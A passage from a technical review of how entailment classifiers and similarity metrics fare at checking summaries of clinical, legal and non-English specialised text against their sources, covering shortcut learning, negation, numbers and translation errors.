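Romanov and Shivade also measured how much knowledge a typical pair requires. They found the concepts mentioned in each premise and hypothesis and counted the links on the shortest path between them. For SNLI they used WordNet, which links everyday English words to broader and related ones, and for MedNLI they used SNOMED-CT, a large terminology that does the same for clinical concepts. The paths in SNLI are mostly about one link long. In MedNLI they usually run to several links, and very few pairs have concepts one link apart.

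The more links an inference needs, the more likely a classifier is to get it wrong. If a classifier had a 90% chance of having learned each link, and the chances were independent, it would have learned all the links in a four-link inference only 66% of the time.

The comparison is rough because SNOMED-CT and WordNet are structured differently. SNOMED-CT may divide medicine more finely than WordNet divides everyday life, so some of its links would span smaller differences in meaning. Still, the finding helps explain why a list of synonyms is not enough, and why attempts to add clinical knowledge to the models improved them little.

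### Shared words and the word "no"

A hypothesis that follows from a premise often repeats its words, so a classifier can do well in training by treating shared words as a sign of entailment. HANS, a test set from 2019, exposes this shortcut. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes HANS as sentences generated from templates so that word overlap gives the wrong answer, and says none of the leading models of the time could solve it.

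HANS targets three versions of the shortcut:

- Lexical overlap means that all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, in any order. "The judge and the president advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge".
- Subsequence overlap means that the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The nurse near the doctor fell" does not entail "The doctor fell".
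- Constituent overlap means that the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. "If the wound bled, the surgeon returned" does not entail "The wound bled".

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still describes MNLI models' tendency to associate word overlap with entailment as a known flaw. It found that models trained on diagrams of sentence meaning leaned towards entailment more than models trained on text. Large language models may have a milder form of the problem. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that their accuracy on inference pairs with metaphors tended to fall as sentences grew longer and shared fewer words, but this is a correlation across datasets that also differ in other ways.

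Medical pre-training doesn't stop models from relying on shared words. Nam and colleagues took the entailment pairs that BioBERT got right and a rival model got wrong, and looked at the ten on which BioBERT was most confident. In seven of them, the premise and hypothesis shared words, such as "chest pain".

Negation is another shortcut. People asked to write a false sentence about a premise often negate it, so words such as "no" and "never" became strong clues to contradiction in SNLI and MNLI. Romanov and Shivade quote figures showing that such clues let a classifier that saw only the hypotheses reach an F1 of 67.0 on SNLI and 53.9 on MNLI, compared with about 33 for random guessing.

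The errors Romanov and Shivade published don't show the negation shortcut, although clinical notes seem likely to trigger it because they record at length what a patient does not have. None of their ten examples is a negated hypothesis wrongly labelled contradiction, and their models handled up to 75% of negations correctly. In the two errors they list under negation, the premise rules something out, the hypothesis asserts it without any negative word, and the models predict neutral instead of contradiction. These models had trained on clinical pairs, though, and a classifier trained only on MNLI may behave differently.

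Experiments that Lappin summarises provide further evidence that classifiers rely on surface cues. BERT still scored suspiciously well on normal sentence pairs after researchers trained it on sentences scrambled until they were meaningless. It also scored well when trained on normal sentences and tested on scrambled ones.

### One changed word

Suppose a note reads "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily for a clot in the left leg", and a summary repeats the sentence with "right leg" instead. Fourteen of the fifteen words are the same, so a classifier that relies on overlap will tend to pass it. It will also tend to pass a summary that changes the dose to "50 mg" or replaces warfarin with another drug. These are some of the most dangerous errors a summary can contain. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues report that their model labelled "low fat diet" as entailing "low salt diet".

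The sentence-by-sentence check can make this worse, because it keeps only the highest-scoring source sentence for each summary sentence. If overlap drives the probability, that sentence is likely to be the one the summary misstates.

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took pairs from SNLI's training data and swapped one word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis. For example, a girl hugging her brother on a footbridge entails that siblings are on a bridge. After "footbridge" and "bridge" are swapped, the correct label is neutral. Three models trained on SNLI got 82% to 90% of the original pairs right. On the swapped pairs whose correct label had changed, the models scored 27%, 32% and 51%, mostly because they kept the old answer.

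They also swapped opposites, such as "sunset" and "sunrise", which leaves a contradiction intact. The models still got 73% to 95% of these pairs right, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the two words had never occurred in that order in training. The models had apparently learned many opposites as individual word pairs, without learning that if A is the opposite of B, then B is the opposite of A.

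Opposites from specialised text seldom occur in MNLI. Hyperkalaemia and hypokalaemia, too much and too little potassium in the blood, differ by two letters but call for opposite treatments. Lessor and lessee are on opposite sides of a contract. If a classifier wasn't trained on examples that contrast the two words, it can use only their similar spelling and identical surroundings, which both favour entailment.

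The models in this test are old, and larger ones have learned many more pairs, but the test is still useful because it is easy to repeat. Anyone with a set of supported claims can change one drug, dose or side of the body in each and count how many altered claims a classifier still passes.

### Long sources

MNLI's premises average 22 words, while the news articles in FactCC, a collection of labelled summary sentences, average 546. Using FactCC, Mishra and colleagues found that length matters a great deal.

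In one study, researchers trained copies of RoBERTa on different datasets. The copy trained on MNLI reached a balanced accuracy of 51.9% with whole articles as premises, and 69.9% when they split each article into short segments and took the highest score. They trained another copy on RACE, a set of exam questions about reading passages, which Mishra and colleagues had converted into premise-hypothesis pairs. The premises in that set average 271 words, and this copy reached 86.6% on whole articles.

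Technical terms cannot explain a gap of 35 points on news, which contains few of them. Mishra and colleagues also checked whether RACE had more suitable vocabulary by measuring what share of the words in several reading tests appeared in each training set. On CosmosQA, a test about everyday situations, the share was 84% for MNLI and 85% for RACE, yet the MNLI classifier got 38% of the questions right and the RACE classifier 74%. Keeping only questions whose words were nearly all in the training data barely changed either score.

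RACE differs from MNLI in length, but many of its questions also require a reader to combine facts from several places, so part of the gain may come from practice in combining evidence. Either way, court judgments and research articles, which are often many times longer than news stories, would be a problem for an MNLI classifier even if every word were familiar.

### Two texts about different things

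The labels in SNLI and MNLI are based on the assumption that premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call this assumption reference determinacy in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. In their example from SNLI, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, which is correct only if both sentences describe the same drive. Otherwise the sentences are unrelated, and the label should be neutral.

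Chen and colleagues examined 500 sentence pairs from SNLI and 500 from MNLI, and found that in almost half of them it was unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing.

The RefNLI test set was built to measure this effect. It pairs claims from two fact-checking datasets with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, and contains 1,143 pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong article but a RoBERTa classifier still answered entailment or contradiction. When the pairs were labelled by hand, 905 were judged neutral, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. The other 135 were left as ambiguous because the answer depended on whom or what the sentence was about.

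A classifier trained on MNLI was correct in only 11% of its contradiction verdicts and 63% of its entailment verdicts. Google's large language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra, given eight worked examples in its prompt, was correct in 37% and 57% respectively. Error rates would be lower in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only pairs that a similar classifier had already misclassified.

Most of the false contradictions are harmless in a consistency check, because the correct label is usually neutral and the check treats neutral and contradiction alike. False entailments matter more because they let unsupported claims through. They are a risk in specialised documents, which often contain near-identical statements about different subjects. For example, a discharge note may say that the patient's mother had diabetes, and a trial report gives the same kinds of measurements for the drug group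 and the placebo group.

Classifiers have trouble with long documents, so the usual remedy is to split the source into sentences, but a classifier may then lose track of whom each sentence is about. One RefNLI claim is that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a film director in 2001. The retrieved sentence says that "he" made his debut in 2009, and without the rest of the article nobody can tell who "he" is.

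Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by removing entailment and contradiction pairs from the training data if the two sentences shared very few words, on the theory that such labels often depended on the assumption. Precision rose from 26% to 32% for entailment and from 16% to 20% for contradiction, but the classifier found somewhat fewer of the true cases of each. The fix probably makes the classifier worse on specialised text, because it removes the examples of entailment with few shared words that a classifier would need to connect "CP" with "angina".

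### Where "neutral" begins

Two doctors who labelled the same clinical pairs for Romanov and Shivade agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.78. Their disagreements were mostly about whether a statement was definitely or only possibly true. One doctor would think of what is generally the case while the other thought of an exception, such as a patient who was lying.

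Models also have trouble telling entailment from neutral. In Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' results for InferSent on MedNLI, 167 of the 289 errors (58%) confuse the two. Some of these may not be clear mistakes. In one listed error, the premise is "Patient has diabetes" and the hypothesis says that the patient arrived with high blood sugar and a changed mental state. The label is entailment, but the model's answer, neutral, is easier to defend because many diabetics arrive at hospital with neither.

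Fields also differ in how strictly they judge whether a text supports a statement. MNLI's standard is what an ordinary reader would accept, whereas in statute law a statement that usually holds is wrong if it fails in one exceptional case. A classifier that applies the everyday standard will therefore tend to pass legal statements that a lawyer would reject, even if it handles legal vocabulary well. This may be one reason why the DeBERTa entry in the 2023 COLIEE competition passed so many statements that the law did not support, even after training on legal questions.

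### How much is due to the terms themselves?

On current evidence, unfamiliar word forms explain only a small part of the loss of accuracy. In the tests of whole words and written-out abbreviations, accuracy on MedNLI changed by at most two points, whereas direct transfer from everyday English lowered it by 21 to 29 points. In the *MSciNLI* tests that Lappin summarises, RoBERTa's F1 also fell by only about two points on an area of computer science missing from its training data. A new area brings new terms but keeps the style of writing and the method of labelling, so this result suggests that new terms alone have a limited effect.

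Missing knowledge matters more. The gain from medical pre-training and the gap between experts and non-experts both suggest an effect of between two and ten points. It is hard to be more precise because medical pre-training teaches a model terms, facts and writing style at once.

All of these tests used classifiers that had trained on pairs from the same field or a neighbouring one. A classifier trained only on MNLI has had less chance to learn the terms, so they may cost it more. The experiment that would settle the question is simple to describe. Take one MNLI classifier, leave it unchanged, and score it on several versions of the same clinical pairs:

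| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "WBC 12, Hct 41." | "WBC slightly elevated" |
| Plain words | The white blood cell count is 12, and red cells make up 41% of the blood. | The white blood cell count is slightly high. |
| Plain words plus the missing fact | The same, followed by: A normal white blood cell count is at most 11. | The white blood cell count is slightly high. |

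The gain in accuracy from rewriting the original in plain words would measure the effect of the terms, and the further gain from adding the fact would measure the effect of missing knowledge. Any remaining gap between accuracy on the last version and the classifier's 90% on MNLI would have to come from other causes, such as different labelling standards or the habits of the people who wrote the pairs.

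Rewriting technical terms in plain language would need care. Replacing "angina" with "chest pain" in the hypothesis "Patient has no angina" would make it a near copy of the premise, so the classifier could succeed through overlap alone. A fairer paraphrase is "pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart". Doctors would have to recheck the labels after rewriting, since a paraphrase can change the right answer. Rewording some everyday pairs in the same way would help show how much rewording alone affects the scores. With MedNLI's 1,422 test pairs, if the rewriting changed whether the classifier was right on a tenth of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points, small enough to detect any effect that matters in practice.

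The reverse experiment is cheaper because it needs no doctors. It replaces ordinary words with technical synonyms, such as "cephalalgia" for "headache", in MNLI pairs that the classifier gets right. The labels, length, style and labelling standard stay the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the words. Replacing a word in only the premise or only the hypothesis would show whether the classifier can connect a technical term with its plain equivalent, and replacing it in both would show how much an unfamiliar word lowers accuracy even when the classifier could simply match it.

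## Can word matching or embedding similarity do the check instead?

Word matching and embedding similarity can't replace an entailment classifier, because they measure how much two texts resemble each other. A claim can closely resemble its source and still contradict it, or follow from the source without resembling it. Many evaluations of specialised summaries rely on these methods because they take less compute than a classifier and need no labelled pairs.

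Researchers mostly use these scores to compare a machine-written text with a reference, a human-written text on the same subject. A consistency check compares the machine-written text with its source instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

### How the scores work

Word-overlap F1 ignores word order and counts shared words. If the claim has c words, the source has s words, and m words appear in both, then

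$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{s}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+s}$$

ROUGE, the usual family of scores for summaries, builds on this idea. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Entity matching leaves out ordinary words and compares only terms such as diseases, drugs and parts of the body. A program extracts a set of entities from each text, E<sub>c</sub> from the claim and E<sub>s</sub> from the source, and the formulas stay the same:

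$$P = \frac{|E_c \cap E_s|}{|E_c|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E_c \cap E_s|}{|E_s|}$$

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a vector of length 1, so the product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Each claim word x<sub>i</sub> gets the score of its most similar source word y<sub>j</sub>, and precision is the average:

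$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\max_{j}\; x_i \cdot y_j$$

Recall is calculated the same way, starting from the source's words. The method is close to SummaC's, but it compares words instead of sentences and uses similarity instead of the probability of entailment.

Sentence-embedding similarity is even simpler. A model turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v, u·v / (|u||v|).

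### Two pairs worked by hand

"There is no left pleural effusion" means that there is no fluid around the left lung. This sentence and "There is a left pleural effusion" have six words each and share five, so their word-overlap F1 is 2 × 5 / 12 = 0.83. Entity matching does worse, because "left", "pleural" and "effusion" appear in both sentences and the words that differ, "no" and "a", aren't entities.

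In the MedNLI example about liver tests, "ALT, AST and lactate were elevated" entails "patient has abnormal lfts", but the sentences share no words.

| Pair | Correct label | Word-overlap F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effusion / an effusion | contradiction | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Raised liver enzymes / abnormal "lfts" | entailment | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank the contradiction above the entailment, so no threshold can accept the second pair and reject the first.

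BERTScore reduces the second failure, because "elevated" and "abnormal" probably have fairly similar vectors, but it doesn't fix the first. Suppose the five repeated words each match at 0.95 and the closest match for "no" is 0.60. The precision is then (5 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.89, and in a longer sentence the single wrong word would lower it even less.

### Why opposites end up close together

Language models learn what a word means largely from the words around it. Opposites such as "left" and "right" in X-ray reports occur in the same surroundings, and so do rival drugs. Warfarin and heparin both appear in sentences about clots and bleeding, so their vectors are likely to be close. Models that embed whole sentences then learn to place texts on the same topic near each other, so a text and its denial are likely to be close too.

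Recent tests show that similarity scores can fail to separate a sentence from its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has "may very well be available" and the other has "may be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose models placed a headline about polar bears and obesity closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated almost identical in meaning. A reference answer and its negation also scored high in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025).

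Someone could have picked these single examples because they look bad. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested the problem more systematically on a common safeguard in software for AI agents. The safeguard embeds an instruction and a rewritten version of it, and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below a fixed threshold. One such safeguard, with a threshold of 0.60, raised no alarm on any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored above 0.83. One rewrite, which scored 0.96, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from anyone with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

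The safeguard's scores did poorly on negation, but they were worst at separating good rewrites from bad ones when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed. These errors matter a great deal in contracts and prescriptions.

Frias attributes the problem to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while fully paraphrasing it replaces nearly every word. In Frias's examples, a reversal and the original shared about 72% of the distinct words in the pair, compared with about 6% for a full paraphrase. A score based on wording will therefore often rate the reversal as the closer match.

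When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. So the vectors hold information about negation, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. Choosing a better threshold doesn't help much, because the best threshold typically differed by 0.26 between pairs with high and low overlap. Retraining may help more. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes embedding models that handled negation better after further training on synthetic examples.

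Frias's test sets are small, with ten pairs per condition, all labelled by one person. Replacing the embedding model with a ready-made entailment classifier gave an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of rewrites but only 0.53 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) on a separately written set, so an entailment classifier may not solve the problem either.

### Numbers and medical terms

Blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 call for very different responses, but sentences reporting them are almost identical. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, use this example to explain why they tested 13 embedding models on numbers. Each of their 1,000 test items has a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differ only in the number, such as stakes of 20% and 5%. A model passes an item if it places the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one.

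Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Models built on large language models did somewhat better than older types (56% against 51%). Accuracy averaged 62% on decimals such as 0.8 but fell to chance on four-digit whole numbers. Deng and colleagues think accuracy was low mainly because developers train these models to capture the overall meaning of a sentence or paragraph, which rarely depends on one figure.

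Their task is harder than most consistency checks because the model has to work out that 20 is more than 15, whereas a summary usually only has to repeat the figure in the source. But embeddings are also unreliable for checking whether a figure has been repeated correctly. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity between two embedded numbers depended more on shared digits than on how close the values were, so an embedding model may rate 50 mg as more similar to 500 mg than to 49 mg.

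Medical training improves similarity scores for technical terms, but it can raise the wrong ones as well. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares several measures on pairs of medical terms and selects an embedding model trained on medical text. Some of that model's scores are:

| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Arm / Upper extremity | close in meaning | 0.90 |
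| Bladder / Head-and-neck | different | 0.77 |
| CHF / Congestive heart failure | abbreviation | 0.74 |
| RCC / Renal cell carcinoma | abbreviation | 0.74 |
| GIST / Gastro-intestinal stromal tumour | abbreviation | 0.71 |

The other two measures gave the three abbreviations at most 0.27, so the medical model handles more of the vocabulary. But it gives two unrelated parts of the body a higher similarity score than an abbreviation and its expansion. A threshold low enough to accept the abbreviations would also accept a summary that put a tumour in the wrong place.

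Similarity is a poor check on everyday text too. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested it on HaluEval, a general-domain collection of answers, dialogue replies and summaries, half of which contain errors that ChatGPT was prompted to insert. Cosine similarity between the source and the response had an AUROC of about 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because correct and incorrect responses use much the same words. Chundru and Biswas don't say whether they counted high similarity as a sign of support or of error, but reversing the ranking would only raise the AUROC to about 0.62. An entailment classifier trained on MNLI alone reached 0.65, while one fine-tuned on HaluEval reached 0.98.

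### Support runs one way

"There is a small left pleural effusion" entails "There is a left pleural effusion". The reverse doesn't hold, because the effusion might be large. Cosine similarity is the same whichever sentence comes first, so it can't distinguish a summary that leaves out a detail from one that invents it. Word-overlap F1 can't either, because it is 2 × 6 / 13 = 0.92 in both directions.

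Using precision alone makes the score depend on which sentence is the claim. All six words of the shorter sentence appear in the longer one, so precision is 1.0 when the shorter one is the claim. When the longer one is the claim, precision is 6/7, or 0.86, because "small" has no match.

But one-way word matching only measures whether the claim adds words. If the source is "No evidence of tumour" and the claim is "Evidence of tumour", every word of the claim is in the source, so the precision is 1.0 even though the claim contradicts the source. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* warns that embeddings may treat these two phrases as similar.

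### An entity score with a classifier added

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, tried to keep the advantages of entity matching while catching contradictions. They trained a system to write reports from chest X-rays, rewarding it for agreeing with a radiologist's report on the same images.

Their simpler reward was the F1 score for exact entity matches. In one example, an earlier system's report describes a left-sided pleural effusion that has grown, while the radiologist's report rules out any effusion on the left. The two reports share the entities "pleural" and "effusion", so the false statement scores 33.3 out of 100. A system trained on this reward can also raise its score by mentioning more diseases than the images show.

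The improved reward adds an entailment classifier, which Miura and colleagues had adapted to radiology. For each entity e in the generated report, the program takes the sentence that contains it and uses BERTScore to find the most similar sentence in the radiologist's report. The classifier then labels the pair, with the radiologist's sentence as premise. With E as the set of entities in the radiologist's report, the credit for e is:

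$$\phi(e, E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \in E \text{ and the label is not contradiction} \\ 1 & \text{if the label is entailment} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program repeats this in the other direction to get recall. In the example, the closest sentence is "There is no left pleural effusion", the label is contradiction, and both entities lose their credit. The second line of the formula also gives credit to a correct finding that is worded differently, which exact matching would miss.

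Miura and colleagues trained one version of their system with each reward, in both cases alongside BERTScore, and compared five common findings in its reports with those in the radiologists' reports. The version trained with exact entity matching reported 73.2% of the radiologists' findings, and 46.3% of the findings it reported were correct. The version trained with the classifier reported fewer of the radiologists' findings (65.1%), but a larger share of its own findings were correct (50.3%). Both versions had an F1 of 56.7.

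The rewards can also serve as scores for finished reports. Their correlation with the accuracy of the findings was 0.155 for BERTScore, 0.196 for entity matching and 0.255 for entity matching with the classifier, all of which are weak. The accuracy figures came from a program that reads reports, so they only approximate a radiologist's opinion. The system trained with the classifier still made some errors. In one case, the radiologist wrote that mild edema could not be excluded, and the system stated that it was present.

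### Comparisons with expert judgement

Several studies have compared these scores with the judgements of people who know the field, and the agreement is mostly poor. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) had annotators with biomedical training compare 597 machine-written conclusions for medical literature reviews with the reviews' own conclusions. The annotators judged whether the conclusions in each pair described the same patients, treatment and outcome, and whether they agreed on the direction of the effect, for example that a drug helps or makes no difference. The table gives each score's correlation with those judgements.

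| Score | Same patients, treatment and outcome | Same direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cosine, embeddings trained on SNLI and MNLI | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of patients, treatments and outcomes | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The overlap score in the last row, a form of entity matching, is useful for checking the topic but not the finding. The embedding model in the third row was trained on the same pairs as an entailment classifier, but reducing each text to a single vector and taking the cosine worked no better than counting words.

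The metrics ranked whole systems even less accurately. The system BERTScore ranked first of six came last when five raters compared summaries side by side, and the raters' favourite came fifth on both BERTScore and ROUGE.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) found something similar with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*. Three word-based scores, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU, rated three set-ups about equally. But medical experts found factual inconsistencies in fewer than 10% of the summaries from the best set-up, a significantly lower share than for the other two.

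Results are more mixed for clinical notes. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compared 21 scores with expert annotations on seven datasets. The recall versions of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore had average correlations of −0.46 and −0.47 with the rate of omitted facts, where a strong negative value is good. Their correlations with the rate of invented facts were only −0.20 and −0.19. This makes sense because an omission reduces the share of the reference that reappears in the note, whereas an invented fact mainly lowers precision, as does harmless rewording.

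Giving medical words double weight in BERTScore hardly changed the correlation between its precision and invented facts, which went from −0.30 to −0.32. The strongest correlation among the 21 scores was −0.38. On one set of 54 consultation notes, ROUGE-1 precision did much better, at −0.73, but the reference notes in that collection had started as drafts by summarisation software, which makes shared wording more likely.

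Matching synonyms and different forms of the same word improved word matching only slightly in one test. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword expert-validated reference answers to 63 questions about HIV without changing their meaning. A perfect metric would therefore score every reworded answer 1.0. Plain word-overlap F1 averaged 0.47. Adding synonyms and reducing words to their basic forms, so that "diagnosed" matches "diagnosis", raised the average to 0.53.

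Real answers scored far lower, partly because they were longer. One reference answer names *Cryptosporidium parvum* as the most likely cause of a patient's illness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified *Cryptosporidium*, without the species, and explained its reasoning, but its answer scored 0.15. Over the whole test, a small model that Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues included as an example of poor performance averaged 0.15, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which an LLM judge rated among the best, averaged 0.17.

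The synonym-aware score had a correlation of 0.235 with four clinicians' ratings of factual knowledge in nine answers, but with so few answers this could easily be due to chance.

More elaborate entity scores have the same problem. RadGraph F1 compares the findings in two radiology reports and the relations between them, such as which part of the lung a finding is in. Munnangi and colleagues tried it while building FactEHR and found that it did not correlate well with experts' judgements of factuality, though they give no figure.

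### What the scores are still good for

Similarity is a reasonable way to find the part of a source that a claim should be checked against. Miura and colleagues used BERTScore for this, then used the classifier to judge the claim. Munnangi and colleagues used embeddings to match each extracted fact to the closest sentence in a clinical note. Embeddings place opposites close together, which helps here because the classifier should be given any sentence that contradicts the claim. Retrieving several sentences is safer than retrieving one, since the right evidence may share few words with the claim, as in the liver-test example.

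Exact matching is also good at catching numbers and names that appear nowhere in the source. A program can search the source for every figure, drug and person in a summary and flag any it doesn't find. If a summary changes the warfarin dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the search for "50" fails, whereas an embedding of the text would barely change. The program should convert units and number words first, or it will flag "500 mg" when the source has "0.5 g". A list of synonyms stops it from flagging a drug that the summary calls by its brand name. Totals and percentages that the summary's writer calculated will still cause false alarms.

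A summary that passes this test may still be wrong. A note that mentions both legs contains the word "right", so the search won't catch a summary that puts a left-leg clot in the right leg. An incorrect dose of 50 mg will also pass if the note lists 50 mg of another drug.

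## What happens when the specialised text is not in English?

A classifier trained on English pairs loses accuracy in other languages, even on everyday text. For one multilingual model, the loss ranges from about 4 points in Spanish to 16 in Urdu. With Vietnamese clinical notes or Hindi summaries of court judgments, both the language and the specialised text reduce accuracy, and it is unclear how the two effects combine.

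### Three ways to reuse English training data

Developers who need a check in another language usually start from MNLI or similar English data, and there are three ways to use it.

One option is to fine-tune a multilingual model. Models such as XLM-R and mDeBERTa first learn from unlabelled text in about 100 languages, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar internal representations across languages. Developers then fine-tune the model only on English sentence pairs labelled for entailment and hope that it can also judge entailment in other languages.

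Another approach is to machine-translate the MNLI training pairs, keep the label each pair had in English, and fine-tune a model on the translations.

The last option is to translate both the source and the claim into English and compare them with an English classifier. A hospital in Hanoi could then use a classifier already trained on English clinical pairs, but every translation error would carry over into the check. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, warn that fact-checking through translation has its own performance gaps between languages.

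### Scores on everyday text

XNLI is the standard test of this kind of transfer. It contains 7,500 new English pairs, labelled by hand and translated into 14 languages, for 112,500 pairs in all, according to Ngo, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *VLSP 2021*. Every language has the same pairs, so a lower score in Hindi can't be due to harder questions. But the sentences are translated from everyday English, and text originally written in Hindi may be harder.

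The table gives accuracy on XNLI in some of its languages. The figures for XLM-R and mDeBERTa come from Microsoft, which fine-tuned both on English pairs only. The figures for mT5-XXL, a much larger Google model, come from *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022).

| Language | XLM-R-base | mDeBERTa-base | mT5-XXL (two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
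| English | 85.8% | 88.2% | 93.5% |
| Spanish | 80.7% | 84.4% | 91.7% |
| German | 78.7% | 82.7% | 91.2% |
| Chinese | 76.7% | 79.5% | 89.8% |
| Vietnamese | 76.5% | 78.1% | 89.6% |
| Arabic | 73.8% | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| Hindi | 72.4% | 75.9% | 88.7% |
| Swahili | 66.5% | 73.9% | 87.2% |
| Urdu | 68.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |

The gap between English and Urdu is 16 points for mDeBERTa and 7 for mT5-XXL. The smaller gap may be due to mT5-XXL's size, but that model was also trained on some XNLI pairs in all 15 languages and chose between only two labels, because Aharoni and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction. All three models date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones may have smaller gaps.

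### How translation damages a clinical sentence

Phan, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Enriching Biomedical Knowledge for Low-resource Language Through Large-Scale Translation*, machine-translated MedNLI, the English set of clinical pairs, into Vietnamese. They then asked Vietnamese pre-medical students who had studied in the United States to correct the result. The translation system was a strong one for its time, scoring 45.6 on a medical test where Google Translate scored 38.6. (The score, BLEU, counts word sequences shared with a human translation.) It still made errors such as these:

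| English | Machine translation, in effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is post op | The patient has recovered | abbreviation |
| Patient has no PMH | "PMH" left as it was | abbreviation not used in Vietnamese |
| The infant was born at herm | The baby was born in a place called Herm | "term" misspelled |
| The patient had post-term delivery | The patient had a pre-term delivery | none in the English |

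The last error is the most worrying because the original was correct. In Vietnamese, the correct version ends in *sinh muộn* (gave birth late) and the wrong one in *sinh non* (gave birth early). Changing that one word reverses the meaning but would barely lower the BLEU score.

Suppose the sentence is part of an entailment check. A post-term birth is one at 42 weeks or later, and these two pairs show what the error can do:

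| Source | Claim | Correct label | Label if "post-term" becomes "pre-term" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby was born at 42 weeks. | The patient had post-term delivery. | entailment | contradiction |
| The patient had post-term delivery. | The patient had pre-term delivery. | contradiction | entailment |

If the first pair is in translated training data, it keeps its original label, so the classifier learns that a birth at 42 weeks is early. If a hospital translates its texts before checking them, the same kind of mistranslation causes a false alarm on the first pair. On the second pair, it hides a real error by making the source and the claim identical.

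Correct translations of the same term can differ too. For each English abbreviation, Phan and colleagues allowed the original letters, a Vietnamese expansion or a Vietnamese abbreviation, depending on what Vietnamese medical websites and dictionaries used. A source may therefore use one form and its summary another. Word matching will fail in that case, so a classifier has to know that the two forms mean the same thing.

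Human correction doesn't remove every translation problem. The corrected Vietnamese for a misspelled "osteophytes" (bone spurs) is *viêm xương khớp*, the usual name for osteoarthritis. The two conditions often occur together, but a patient can have one without the other.

Translation can also distort negations and quantities. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, "Narrowing of the vessels" lost its last word and became meaningless. Japanese usually puts the negation at the very end of the sentence, so a translator that drops the end of "no fracture is seen" could reverse the finding. Numbers can change meaning even when nothing is dropped. German and Vietnamese use a full stop to separate thousands, so "1.500 mg" means 1,500 mg, but copied unchanged into English it reads as 1.5 mg.

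### Specialised datasets in Vietnamese

Vietnamese is a useful case because researchers have built entailment datasets in it for general news, health news, clinical notes and statutes.

The corrected clinical set, ViMedNLI, has the same 1,422 test pairs as the English original. Phan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on its training pairs:

| Model | Text it learned from before fine-tuning | Accuracy |
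|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT | Vietnamese, mainly news | 77.29% |
| ViT5 | Vietnamese web pages | 77.85% |
| ViHealthBERT | Vietnamese, including health text | 79.04% |
| ViPubmedT5 | as ViT5, then 20 million translated biomedical abstracts | 81.65% |

The two general models did about as well as the general English BERT that El Boukkouri and colleagues fine-tuned on the English pairs, which scored 77.67%. The language may therefore make little difference once a classifier has trained on clinical pairs in that language. But the comparison favours Vietnamese, because the students had corrected the spelling and expanded many abbreviations. Medical pre-training raised ViT5's score by 3.8 points, even though all of the added text was machine-translated.

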